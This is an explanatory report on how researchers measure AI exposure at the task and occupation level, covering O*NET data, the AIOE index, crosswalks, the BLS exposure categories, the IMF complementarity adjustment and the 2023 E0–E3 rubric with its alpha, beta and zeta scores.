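# Task-level and occupation-level measures of AI exposure

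## Occupations, tasks and what an exposure score measures

An AI exposure score estimates how much of a job current AI systems could speed up or perform. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum rely on such estimates to describe which workers AI may affect. Researchers can score a whole occupation, each task within it, or the work of one employee. Their choice affects which jobs appear exposed to generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request.

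### Jobs, occupations, tasks and work activities

A job is the work of one particular worker. An occupation is a group of similar jobs, as defined by an official classification. In the United States that classification is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), and one of its categories is paralegals and legal assistants, who help lawyers by investigating facts, preparing documents and researching precedent. O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* puts their number at 376,200 in 2024. Their job titles include Immigration Paralegal, Litigation Paralegal, Real Estate Paralegal and Legal Clerk. Their daily work probably differs a good deal, but they all share one occupational code.

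A task is a specific piece of work within an occupation, such as filing pleadings with a court clerk. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines it as a unit of work activity that produces output, and distinguishes it from a skill, which is a worker's capability for performing tasks. A paralegal's writing skill, for example, produces output only when the paralegal uses it to write something, such as a brief. The distinction matters because some exposure measures rate tasks and others rate the abilities workers use to perform them. Autor also warns that loose and inconsistent definitions of "task" have confused the field.

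Most exposure measures take their descriptions of work from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Workers in each occupation, outside experts and O*NET's own analysts supply the information. The database has 1,016 occupational titles and detailed data for 923 of them. It lists 14 tasks for paralegals. Several are typical desk work, such as reviewing contracts, researching statutes and summarizing records. The list also includes calling on witnesses to testify, managing attorneys' calendars, and appraising property for estate planning.

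The National Center for O*NET Development's *Data Dictionary* (2026) counts 18,796 task statements in release 30.2, or about 20 per occupation. The next major release, 31.0 in August 2026, has 18,838, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so researchers speak of "occupation-task pairs". The same wording rarely appears under more than one occupation; Mouchel and colleagues found this for about 2 percent of distinct tasks.

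O*NET also records how much each task matters. A task counts as "core" if at least 67 percent of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Other tasks are "supplemental". Respondents also rate frequency on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A less frequent task can be rated more important. Voorhees Center's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, which reproduces O*NET ratings from 2022, shows that paralegals prepare legal documents daily, meet clients "more than weekly", investigate cases "more than monthly" and prepare for trial only "more than yearly". Yet trial preparation scores marginally higher on importance than investigating cases. Anyone who calculates a single figure for the occupation has to decide how much weight to give such a task.

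Task statements are hard to compare across occupations because each is written in the vocabulary of one occupation. Critics of O*NET's predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, said that its occupation-specific descriptions lacked a common language for describing different jobs, according to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010). O*NET therefore adds work activities, which are more general descriptions that group similar tasks across occupations at three levels (detailed, intermediate and general).

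| Level in O*NET 30.2 | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 923 | Paralegals and Legal Assistants |
| Task | 18,796 | Appraise and inventory real and personal property for estate planning |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Inventory materials or equipment |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Read documents or materials to inform work processes |
| General work activity | 41 | Getting Information |

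The three grades of activity form a strict hierarchy, in which every detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity and every intermediate activity belongs to one general activity. Reading documents to inform work processes, for example, falls under getting information. The links between tasks and detailed activities are looser, since one task can involve several detailed activities and one detailed activity covers tasks from many occupations. Release 30.2 has 23,850 of these links, or roughly eleven tasks per detailed activity. Descriptions higher in the table are easier to compare but omit the setting, so "Inventory materials or equipment" doesn't mention a law office or a dead client's estate.

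O*NET surveys individual workers but publishes the results by occupation, so the table has no separate rows for individual jobs. The immigration paralegal and the real estate paralegal therefore share the same 14 tasks and the same ratings.

### The task view of technological change

Analyzing technology through tasks predates generative AI. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) sought to explain why demand for college-educated workers rose as computers spread. They took what they called a machine's-eye view of work, treating it as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could do. On this view, an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A new technology affects only some of them, so its effect on the occupation depends on which tasks the bundle contains.

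Their answer for the computers of the time rested on the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks. A task is routine, in their sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down, as with driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled check. Computers replace workers in routine tasks, but they make workers more productive in nonroutine problem-solving and communication by supplying more and better information. One of the paper's examples is that comprehensive bibliographic searches improve the quality of legal research.

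A short production function expresses both effects. Let *L*<sub>R</sub> be labor in routine tasks, *L*<sub>N</sub> labor in nonroutine tasks, *C* computer capital, and β a number between 0 and 1. Output in the economy is then

*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> · *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

The model adds routine labor and computers together, so a unit of one can replace a unit of the other, and the price of computing sets the wage for routine work. Nonroutine labor is a separate input, and one more unit of it adds β((*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)/*L*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1−β</sup> to output, an amount that rises as *C* grows. As computing becomes cheaper, the same worker can lose the retrieval and filing part of the job while an hour of analysis becomes more valuable. Whether that worker ends up better or worse off depends on the mix of tasks and on how easily the worker can move between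 them.

Autor and colleagues tested the model by combining task ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with census and survey data on workers from 1960 to 1998. Labor shifted away from routine tasks and toward nonroutine analytic and interactive ones, especially in industries that computerized quickly. By their estimate, this shift could explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that contribution came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which a researcher who tracked only the number of people in each occupation would have missed.

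The paper stated in 2003 that very few computer technologies could draw inferences, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. Current language models do all three without anyone having written the rules. Exposure measures therefore still treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, but they use different tests of what a machine can do. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) traces the tests that researchers have tried: expert ratings, the text of patents, AI performance on benchmarks, rubrics applied to task descriptions and, most recently, logs of conversations with AI systems.

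A machine can take over the routine part of a mostly nonroutine task without doing everything the worker did, a qualification from the 2003 paper that still applies. Cash machines, for example, replaced much of what bank tellers do, though they don't verify signatures or make polite conversation. Tasks, like occupations, are bundles of smaller activities, but the official description stops at O*NET's task statements.

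### Exposure, adoption, productivity and displacement

Exposure is the degree to which AI could speed up or perform a piece of work. Mouchel and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a contemporary AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half, at equivalent quality. They take this threshold from a rubric that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, which sorts tasks into classes E0 to E3 by the kind of AI system, if any, that could achieve the reduction. Summarizing case records could plausibly be sped up this much, unlike delivering a subpoena by hand.

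The definition depends on what is feasible with the technology of a given date, so scores become outdated. Mouchel and colleagues point out that employment studies in 2026 still use scores from 2023, which are based on ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year.

Exposure does not guarantee adoption, the actual use of AI by workers. Autor illustrates this with an older technology, the industrial robot, which Nissan used extensively in its Japanese factories and far more sparingly in India, where labor was cheap. The robots could do the same work in both countries, and the difference in use came from cost. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that prevailing exposure measures assess whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely it is and how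 fast it happens. In a law firm, these factors might include client confidentiality and responsibility for a wrong citation.

Yin and Ogut ask researchers to distinguish between what AI can do in a task, whether a worker has adopted it, and how adopters use it. Adoption is hard to measure partly because records from a single AI service can miss a good deal of use. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of legal professionals, who rely on specialized services that a general chatbot's records do not cover.

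The experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed found productivity increases of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. A task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, which would raise output per hour by 100 percent. If the experimental percentages refer to output per hour, most of the gains fell short of that threshold. Over 70 percent of the experiments dealt with simple, well-defined tasks, and all used systems available by September 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current systems do for a paralegal. They do show why a judgment that AI could halve the time should not be treated as a measured gain.

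Displacement means that workers lose their jobs or their tasks to AI. Exposure may or may not lead to it. Autor notes that airport check-in machines took over printing boarding passes but also helped gate agents find alternate flights and issue new tickets. What happens to employment depends partly on demand, since customers may buy much more of something when it becomes cheaper. Wages depend partly on which tasks the technology takes. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a technology that handles the less expert tasks can raise pay for the specialists who remain, while one that makes expert skills widely accessible can lower it, and a paralegal's exposure score would be high in either case.

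### Level of scoring and level of reporting

The phrase "occupation-level measure" does not distinguish the level of scoring from the level of reporting, which are separate choices. The level of scoring is the unit that a person or a model rates for exposure. The level of reporting is the unit for which researchers publish the result or merge it with other data.

In the index by Mouchel and colleagues, seven language models judge each of the 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The researchers then average the task scores within each occupation, weighting each task by its estimated share of working time. The result for paralegals is one number. It looks the same as a number assigned to the title "paralegal" without reading any task statements, but the researchers can trace it back to the 14 judgments behind it. They caution that it is not the share of the occupation that AI will automate.

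Other occupation scores are not based on judgments about tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans, whose index is among the early measures that Yin and Ogut list, linked progress in AI to the abilities that O*NET records for each occupation. For paralegals, written comprehension is the first of those abilities. The published result is again one score per occupation, but nobody can break it down into filing, drafting and meeting clients, because nobody scored those tasks.

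Researchers can also score work activities, a level between tasks and occupations. A single score for "Inventory materials or equipment" applies to every task linked to that activity, whether the worker is listing an estate's furniture or counting stock in a warehouse. This saves effort and makes occupations comparable, but it assumes that the setting does not affect exposure.

Researchers often have to report results by occupation, because large employment surveys record a worker's occupation but not their tasks. In their study of employment, Yin and Ogut had to use occupation codes to merge exposure scores with 13.1 million yearly observations of individuals from the American Community Survey. Such a study compares occupational averages, however detailed the scoring. Task scoring alone also doesn't distinguish between jobs in the same occupation, because a score built on O*NET's task list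 is the same for every paralegal in the country.

The choice of level therefore depends partly on the available data. Few countries keep task descriptions as detailed as O*NET's, and O*NET itself describes occupations rather than individual jobs. Where task data exist, how much does the finer detail add to a single score for the occupation, given the errors it brings? And does the choice of level change conclusions about which workers are exposed and what has happened to their employment?

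## Scoring whole occupations when task descriptions are lacking

Labor force surveys record each person's occupation code, age, education and pay, but not their tasks, and censuses and payroll records usually omit tasks too. A researcher who wants to know whether exposed workers are better paid, or more often women, therefore needs one exposure score per occupation code. Averaging task scores would provide this, but it requires up-to-date task descriptions. According to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, only a few countries maintain such descriptions, including the United States, Italy and Germany.

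Most national statistical offices use categories that align with the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). Its current version, ISCO-08, lists few tasks. In *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026) compared it with O\*NET and a Polish classification that some exposure researchers use, and looked up the same specialist in each.

| Source | Occupations | Tasks | Category for an orthopedic surgeon |
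|---|---|---|---|
| ISCO-08 | 436 | 3,123 | Specialist medical practitioners |
| Polish classification | about 2,500 | 29,753 | Specialist in general surgery |
| O\*NET | about 900 | about 19,000 | Orthopedic surgeons |

ISCO lists about seven tasks per category, and a single category covers all specialist physicians, from surgeons to psychiatrists. The Polish data contain more occupations and tasks than O\*NET but have no separate entry for orthopedic surgeons, so a larger dataset can still lack the detail a researcher needs.

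A survey may record occupations in even less detail than the classification does. In *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) studied workers in six countries. They had four-digit ISCO codes for five of the countries, but for India they had only three-digit codes, which merge several four-digit occupations into one. Even a perfect Indian task list would have been of limited use to them, because they could not have matched it to individual workers at the four-digit level.

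When task data are lacking, researchers score the abilities an occupation requires, rate the occupation from its title, or borrow American scores.

### The AI Occupational Exposure index

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) built the best-known ability score, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. Instead of task statements, they used the 52 abilities that O\*NET rates for every occupation, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Using the same list for all occupations avoids the differences in vocabulary between one occupation's task statements and another's.

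They began with ten applications of AI in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had recorded progress since 2010. Two involve playing games (board games such as chess, and video games), three involve images (recognizing objects in them, interpreting what they show and creating them), and three involve language (answering questions about a text, modeling language and translating it). The last two are turning speech into text and recognizing instrumental music. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then answered survey questions about how each application relates to each ability. Their answers gave a relatedness score *x*<sub>ij</sub> between 0 and 1 for application *i* and ability *j*. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The exposure of an ability is the sum over the ten applications:

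*A*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>ij</sub>

An ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5.

The next step moves from abilities to occupations. O\*NET rates how important each ability is in an occupation, on a scale from 1 to 5, and what level of it the work requires, on a scale up to 7. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 and a level of 4.88, while static strength has an importance of 1 and a level of 0. With *I*<sub>jk</sub> for the importance of ability *j* in occupation *k* and *L*<sub>jk</sub> for its level, the index is

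AIOE<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*A*<sub>j</sub> · *L*<sub>jk</sub> · *I*<sub>jk</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> (*L*<sub>jk</sub> · *I*<sub>jk</sub>)

An occupation's score is a weighted average of the ability exposures. Static strength has a weight of zero for chief executives, so its exposure doesn't affect their score.

The denominator changes the ranking a lot. Suppose there are only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 2. An office occupation gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and a surgical one gives them 0.6 and 0.6. The weighted sums are 3.8 and 4.8, so the surgical occupation looks more exposed. Dividing by the total weights gives 5.4 for the office occupation and 4.0 for the surgical one. Felten and colleagues added this division because occupations that draw on many abilities otherwise rank too high. In their data, surgeons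 had the third highest sum and physicists the fourth. After the division, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th out of 774. The division doesn't change the exposure of a surgeon's reasoning and reading, but it counts them as only part of what the work requires.

Finally, the researchers standardized the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Physicists' score of 1.35 is therefore 1.35 standard deviations above the average for all occupations. It does not mean that AI could do any particular fraction of a physicist's work. The index also does not distinguish between AI replacing workers and helping them.

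Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest scores, and dancers, fitness trainers and painters' helpers the lowest, mainly because cognitive abilities relate more closely to all ten applications than physical abilities do. Surgeons and meat slaughterers both need steady hands and manual dexterity, but surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterers at the 2nd, because surgery also takes a lot of reasoning. Other abilities have a smaller effect. Cognitive abilities make up 80 percent of the weighted requirements for both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile and the technicians at the 68th. Most of the accountants' remaining abilities are sensory, such as vision and hearing, which score higher than physical strength or coordination.

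People on Mechanical Turk may not know what AI can do, so Felten and colleagues checked the results using only respondents with graduate degrees or with degrees in computer science or engineering. The links between applications and abilities stayed much the same. They also found a strong positive correlation between the index and demand for AI skills in job postings, though demand for AI skills isn't evidence that AI can do the rest of the job.

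I find two other weaknesses harder to dismiss.

 

The ten applications count equally, so language modeling has no more influence on the score than recognizing musical instruments or playing video games, although language models account for most of the AI that office workers now use. Nearly everything in the index depends on cognitive abilities, so it may measure little besides those abilities. Rai argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the AIOE is largely a new label for the cognitive content of occupations. If so, a study that finds lower employment in high-scoring occupations can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that affected office work in the same years.

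### Rating an occupation from its title

The easiest method is to show a person or a language model the name of an occupation, perhaps with its official summary, and ask for a rating. This requires only an occupational classification, so it works in any country that has one. Frey and Osborne's study of computerization started from expert judgments of this kind.

However, the rater has to imagine the tasks, and will probably think of typical ones, such as legal research and drafting for a paralegal. Few people would think of calling witnesses or appraising property for an estate, which are both on O\*NET's list of paralegal tasks. If two raters disagree about paralegals, they may have different views of AI or may just be imagining different tasks, and a single score for the occupation doesn't show which.

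A partial remedy is to have a language model write the task list first and then rate each task. ILO researchers generated such lists for ISCO occupations in 2023. Hurulle and Ekanayake think that careful prompting could make generated lists fit local conditions better, but warn that the lists depend heavily on the model's training data. A model trained on far more text about American clinics than about Sri Lankan ones could list American tasks for a Sri Lankan job.

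### Importing US scores through a crosswalk

Many studies of other countries attach scores built on O\*NET to local occupation codes. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite research on South Asia that does this with the AIOE, and a study of Indian job advertisements that does it with a patent-based score.

A crosswalk links the codes through a table that matches the categories of one classification to those of another. A score may pass through several crosswalks, from O\*NET's eight-digit codes to six-digit SOC codes, then to four-digit ISCO codes, and in some countries to a national classification. Wherever several categories merge into one, researchers have to combine their scores. This happens even between US classifications. Felten and colleagues, for example, averaged scores for 832 O\*NET occupations to produce scores for 774 SOC occupations.

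Suppose that one national code covers three US occupations with exposure scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The correct average for the code depends on how many people work in each. If their shares of employment are 60, 30 and 10 percent, it is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35

With the shares reversed, it is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.65

The national survey records only the combined code, so the researcher usually doesn't know the shares. A simple average gives 0.5 in both cases, so two countries with these opposite mixes would appear equally exposed in that code, although their true averages differ by 0.3. Weighting by US employment shares would not solve the problem, because both countries would then get the American average. A larger survey would not help either, because the error is in the score, not the sample. Even the correct average describes few workers well. In the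 first country it is 0.35, but nobody has that score, and most people in the code have a score of 0.2.

How much this matters depends on how often the merged occupations differ and whether the errors cancel out. Pizzinelli and colleagues used simple averages to convert SOC scores to ISCO, then repeated the analysis with employment weights and got extremely similar results. That is reassuring about their national totals. But the weights came from the American Community Survey, so the check can't show whether Indian or Colombian codes contain a similar mix of occupations to American ones.

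Using a crosswalk also means assuming that people with the same occupation do similar things everywhere. Hurulle and Ekanayake ask whether a pediatrician in the United States has the same tasks as one in a developing Asian country, where resources, patient loads and the scope of practice may all differ. They find the assumption easier to defend for software engineers than for farmers, whose work depends on soil, climate and local access to technology. Pizzinelli and colleagues reply in part that classifications already account for some of these differences. For example, a factory worker who uses hardly any machinery would be coded as a manufacturing laborer, not a machine operator. This is a fair point about equipment, but it helps less with pediatricians, who have the same code in both countries.

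Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to let exposure itself vary by country. They had a language model rate 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries, producing 2.33 million ratings. The share of tasks rated as exposed ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. The figures cover all automation, including robots and ordinary software, and a task counts as exposed only if the technology can do it cost-effectively. Part of the range therefore reflects wages, infrastructure and capital, which this report's definition of exposure leaves out.

 

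The atlas also uses the American task list for every country. It gives reason to doubt that a single score for each task applies in every country, but it can't show whether a Sudanese pediatrician does the same tasks as an American one.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

On August 27, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published AI exposure categories (low, moderate, high and very high) for 831 occupations, alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. BLS reported exposure by occupation even though the United States has the most detailed task data of any country in this debate.

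BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains how the agency combined five outside sources. Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues produced the three theoretical sources, which compare what AI can do with what the work requires. The other two draw on observed use of AI services. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic analyzed use of the company's Claude models, and Tomlinson and colleagues of Microsoft analyzed conversations with its Copilot assistant.

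| Source | Type | What it scores | Date of the AI data or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Theoretical | Abilities | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Theoretical | Tasks | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Theoretical | Tasks | 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Observed use | Tasks | 2023 ratings, 2025 use |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Observed use | Intermediate work activities | Mostly 2024 |

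The five sets of scores have different units, so BLS first converted each to percentile ranks. An occupation's rank is the share of occupations in the same source with a strictly lower score. Eloundou and colleagues publish six versions of their measure, and BLS took the median of the six ranks. Of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source, 211 had no score, and BLS estimated these from the other sources and the occupation's broad SOC group. For each occupation, it then calculated one median for the three theoretical sources and another for the two observed ones. A clustering algorithm used these two medians to sort the occupations into four groups.

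Disagreement between sources affects the two medians differently. If the theoretical ranks are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, the median is 0.85, and the low rank hardly matters. If the observed ranks are 0.90 and 0.40, the median is their midpoint, 0.65, which is far from both. The sources also overlap, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues with a different language model, and when the ranks from these two sources agree closely, the ability-based index can barely move the theoretical median. Anthropic's measure counts AI use only for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as possible to speed up.

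BLS gives no explicit reason for reporting four broad groups instead of a score. Broad groups are a sensible choice, though, given that BLS calls the effects of AI on employment highly uncertain and offers the categories as an aid to career planning. Someone deciding whether to train as a web developer doesn't need to know whether the occupation is in the 91st or the 93rd percentile. The inputs couldn't support that distinction anyway, because they measure different things and BLS had to estimate some of them. The drawback is that similar occupations on either side of a boundary get different labels, while many dissimilar ones share a label. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the "very high" group contains 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total.

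BLS cautions that the categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it. They also do not separate automation from assistance. A "low" rating does not mean that an occupation is safe. Because ratings are relative to other occupations, a "high" rating does not mean that AI could do a large part of the work. BLS adds that all five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent parts and ignore bottlenecks, where one part of the work holds up the rest.

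The employment projections published the same day illustrate the first warning. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" group. According to TechInformed, BLS projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs, by 2035, while employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4 percent.

Another limitation is that the theoretical sources are based on AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite an estimate by Dominski and Lee that the exposure of a customer service representative's tasks rose from about 50 percent in late 2022 to about 80 percent two years later. Percentile ranks don't change if exposure rises proportionally across all occupations. But they become outdated when AI improves faster at some kinds of work than at others, as it did when models learned to handle images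 and operate software.

### What the occupation level does well

BLS has also used exposure scores for the more modest purpose of choosing which occupations to research. Its projections cover about 800 occupations across about 300 industries, too many for its staff to study in depth. BLS's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* explains that the agency used the AIOE, and later the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations most likely to be affected by AI. Staff then studied these individually and adjusted the projections only where they found convincing evidence. For claims adjusters, they looked at drones that photograph damage and software that drafts a first payout estimate. A rough score is good enough for this, because a researcher who picks the wrong occupation will discover the mistake when reading about it.

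Occupation scores can also be combined with any data that contain occupation codes. Felten and colleagues used employment figures to calculate exposure by industry and by US county. Pizzinelli and colleagues combined the AIOE with survey records and found that 68 percent of employed women and 51 percent of employed men in the United States were in occupations above the median score. A task database would need occupation codes to link its tasks to people before it could be used for this comparison.

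Besides convenience, an argument for scoring whole occupations is that some conditions of work apply to the occupation as a whole. A pilot is responsible for the passengers throughout the flight, and a nursing license covers the nurse rather than a list of separate duties. Pizzinelli and colleagues argue that such conditions influence whether AI will replace workers or support them. Society is less likely to leave AI unsupervised where errors have serious consequences, even if the AI is technically capable.

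They therefore built an index of potential complementarity, θ, from two parts of O\*NET that exposure researchers seldom use. One is work context, the physical and social conditions of a job, from which they chose 11 items. The other is the "job zone", a rating from 1 to 5 of how much education, training and experience an occupation requires. They arranged these in six components:

- communication, from face-to-face discussions and public speaking
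- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health and safety
- physical conditions, from outdoor work and closeness to other people
- criticality, from the consequences of errors and the freedom and frequency of decisions
- routine, from how unstructured the work is and how little of it is already automated
- skills, from the job zone

Licensing is not among them, though occupations that require a license often have a high job zone. The index θ is the simple average of the six components, on a scale from 0 to 1. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. The adjusted exposure of occupation *i* is

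C-AIOE<sub>i</sub> = AIOE<sub>i</sub> · (1 − (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>MIN</sub>))

where θ<sub>MIN</sub> is the lowest value, 0.31. Hand cutters keep their original score, an occupation with the median θ loses 27 percent of it, and oral surgeons lose 47 percent. The multiplication makes sense only while scores are positive, since reducing a negative standardized score by 27 percent would move it up toward the average. The result is also no longer a measure of exposure alone. Pizzinelli and colleagues interpret a higher value as a greater risk that AI will replace workers in the occupation.

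The adjustment separates occupations with similar AIOE scores. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure, but lawyers have much higher complementarity, so their adjusted score is lower. Managers and professionals move down, and clerical workers have the highest adjusted scores of any broad group.

On the unadjusted index, about 40 percent of British workers and almost 30 percent of American workers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, against less than 15 percent in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. Adjusting for complementarity almost closes this gap, because the rich countries have more managers and professionals. India is less exposed on both measures because so many of its workers are in agriculture. Within countries, exposed occupations with low complementarity are spread fairly evenly across the earnings distribution, while those with high complementarity are concentrated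 at the top.

These results depend on the weight given to complementarity, which no data determine. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the 11 items using their own judgment and weighted the six components equally. When they halved the strength of the adjustment, substantial gaps remained between the rich countries and most of the others. They accept that the adjustment may need to be weaker as AI becomes more reliable and people trust it with more. They caution that high complementarity does not protect a worker who lacks the skills to use AI.

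Treating responsibility as a property of the whole occupation also ignores differences between tasks. A surgeon is responsible for the patient's life during an operation, but much less is at stake in scheduling or drafting a routine letter. The adjustment reduces the surgeon's exposure by the same percentage for all of this work. Responsibility may well prevent a hospital from replacing its surgeons, the outcome that interests the IMF researchers, while still allowing it to hand their paperwork to AI.

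The IMF's most quoted figures come from the same method. According to IMF slides, about 40 percent of workers worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, are in high-exposure occupations. "High" means above the median occupation, so half of all occupations would qualify however capable AI was. The figures show that workers in advanced economies are concentrated in the more exposed half, not that AI could do most of the work of 60 percent of them. Pizzinelli and colleagues say that the AIOE is unsuited to counting exposed workers in absolute terms.

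### What a single score leaves out

Two occupations could both score 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 even if AI could completely take over half of the tasks in one and none of the others, but help a little with every task in the second. An employer would divide the work differently in the first occupation, and perhaps only buy software for the second. If the rater scored each occupation without looking at its tasks, this difference can't be recovered from the scores.

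Everyone with the same occupation code also gets the same score, and researchers still can't tell which of them do more exposed work by adding survey data on their ages and salaries.

Change within an occupation is just as hard to detect. If paralegals delegate document review to AI and spend the time saved with clients, their occupation code stays the same, and their exposure score doesn't change until somebody revises the underlying ratings.

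## Scoring tasks and combining them into an occupation score

To score tasks, most researchers follow the method in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) or reuse its results. Researchers at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania wrote the paper, and the journal *Science* published a version in 2024.

### The 2023 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues rate tasks by whether a large language model, or software built on one, could halve the time a task takes at equivalent quality. Quality is equivalent if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. They call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary but easy for raters to interpret, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. In their trial ratings, the threshold corresponded closely to whether AI could do the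 core of a task or nearly all of it.

Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop, the usual software and OpenAI's most powerful language model. They were to assume the model handled only text, accepted at most 2,000 words of context, and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. They then chose one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the rubric |
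|---|---|---|
| E0 | No exposure | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
| E1 | Direct exposure: the model alone could halve the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
| E2 | Tool-dependent exposure: the model alone may not be enough, but additional software could halve the time | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
| E3 | Exposure that requires a system for viewing or creating images | Editing digital images according to instructions |

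Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 with E2 in all their analyses, so in practice there are three classes.

The rubric's worked examples show how broad E2 is. Prescribing allergy medication is E2, even though a physician must make the final decision. Negotiating contracts is E2 because each party could describe its position and a model could then resolve the dispute, although the rubric notes that many people would have to accept new tools first. A task can count as exposed even if AI could not do it without the worker and nobody has built the necessary software, as long as a rater finds that software easy to imagine.

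The boundary between E1 and E2 reflects the technology of early 2023. Summarizing documents of more than 2,000 words and looking up current facts were E2 capabilities then, but ordinary chatbots can now do both. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the labels in 2026 for a chatbot that can plan, browse the web and work in office software through the worker's own account. Under their version, a task can move from E2 to E1 even though the work hasn't changed.

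### Human and GPT-4 raters

Eloundou and colleagues produced two sets of ratings. For the human set, people rated O\*NET's detailed work activities and some of its tasks, and the researchers converted the activity ratings into task ratings. The researchers themselves rated activities that clearly required physical effort or dexterity. Hired annotators, who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models before, rated the rest. These annotators came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to.

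That was a problem for activities such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which O\*NET links both to casino cashiers who cash checks for patrons and to online merchants who email order confirmations. The merchant needs only a computer, while the cashier presumably has to be at the counter. Eloundou and colleagues collected additional ratings of specific tasks where the disagreement was large.

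An early version of GPT-4 produced the second set of ratings. It rated all 19,265 occupation-task pairs in the O\*NET release of the time, so it was always given the occupation along with the task. Eloundou and colleagues had adjusted its instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own labels. The two sets agree strongly on occupation averages and less on individual tasks, but because of this adjustment, their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. They treat the human ratings as their primary results but regard neither set as the truth.

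### Alpha, beta and zeta

Three summary scores differ only in how much credit they give to tool-dependent tasks. Let *e*<sub>1</sub> be the share of an occupation's tasks labeled E1, and *e*<sub>2</sub> the share labeled E2 or E3. Then

α = *e*<sub>1</sub>

β = *e*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5 · *e*<sub>2</sub>

ζ = *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are directly exposed, five are tool-dependent and three are unexposed. Its α is 0.2, its β is 0.45 and its ζ is 0.7.

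Alpha (α) is meant as a lower bound and zeta (ζ) as an upper bound that assumes all the imagined software exists. Beta (β) gives half credit to tasks that need this software, because building and introducing it takes further investment. The choice of one half does not come from data, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data could settle it, because it depends on how much unrealized potential someone wants to count as exposure today. For any credit *c* between 0 and 1, the score is α + *c* · (ζ − α).

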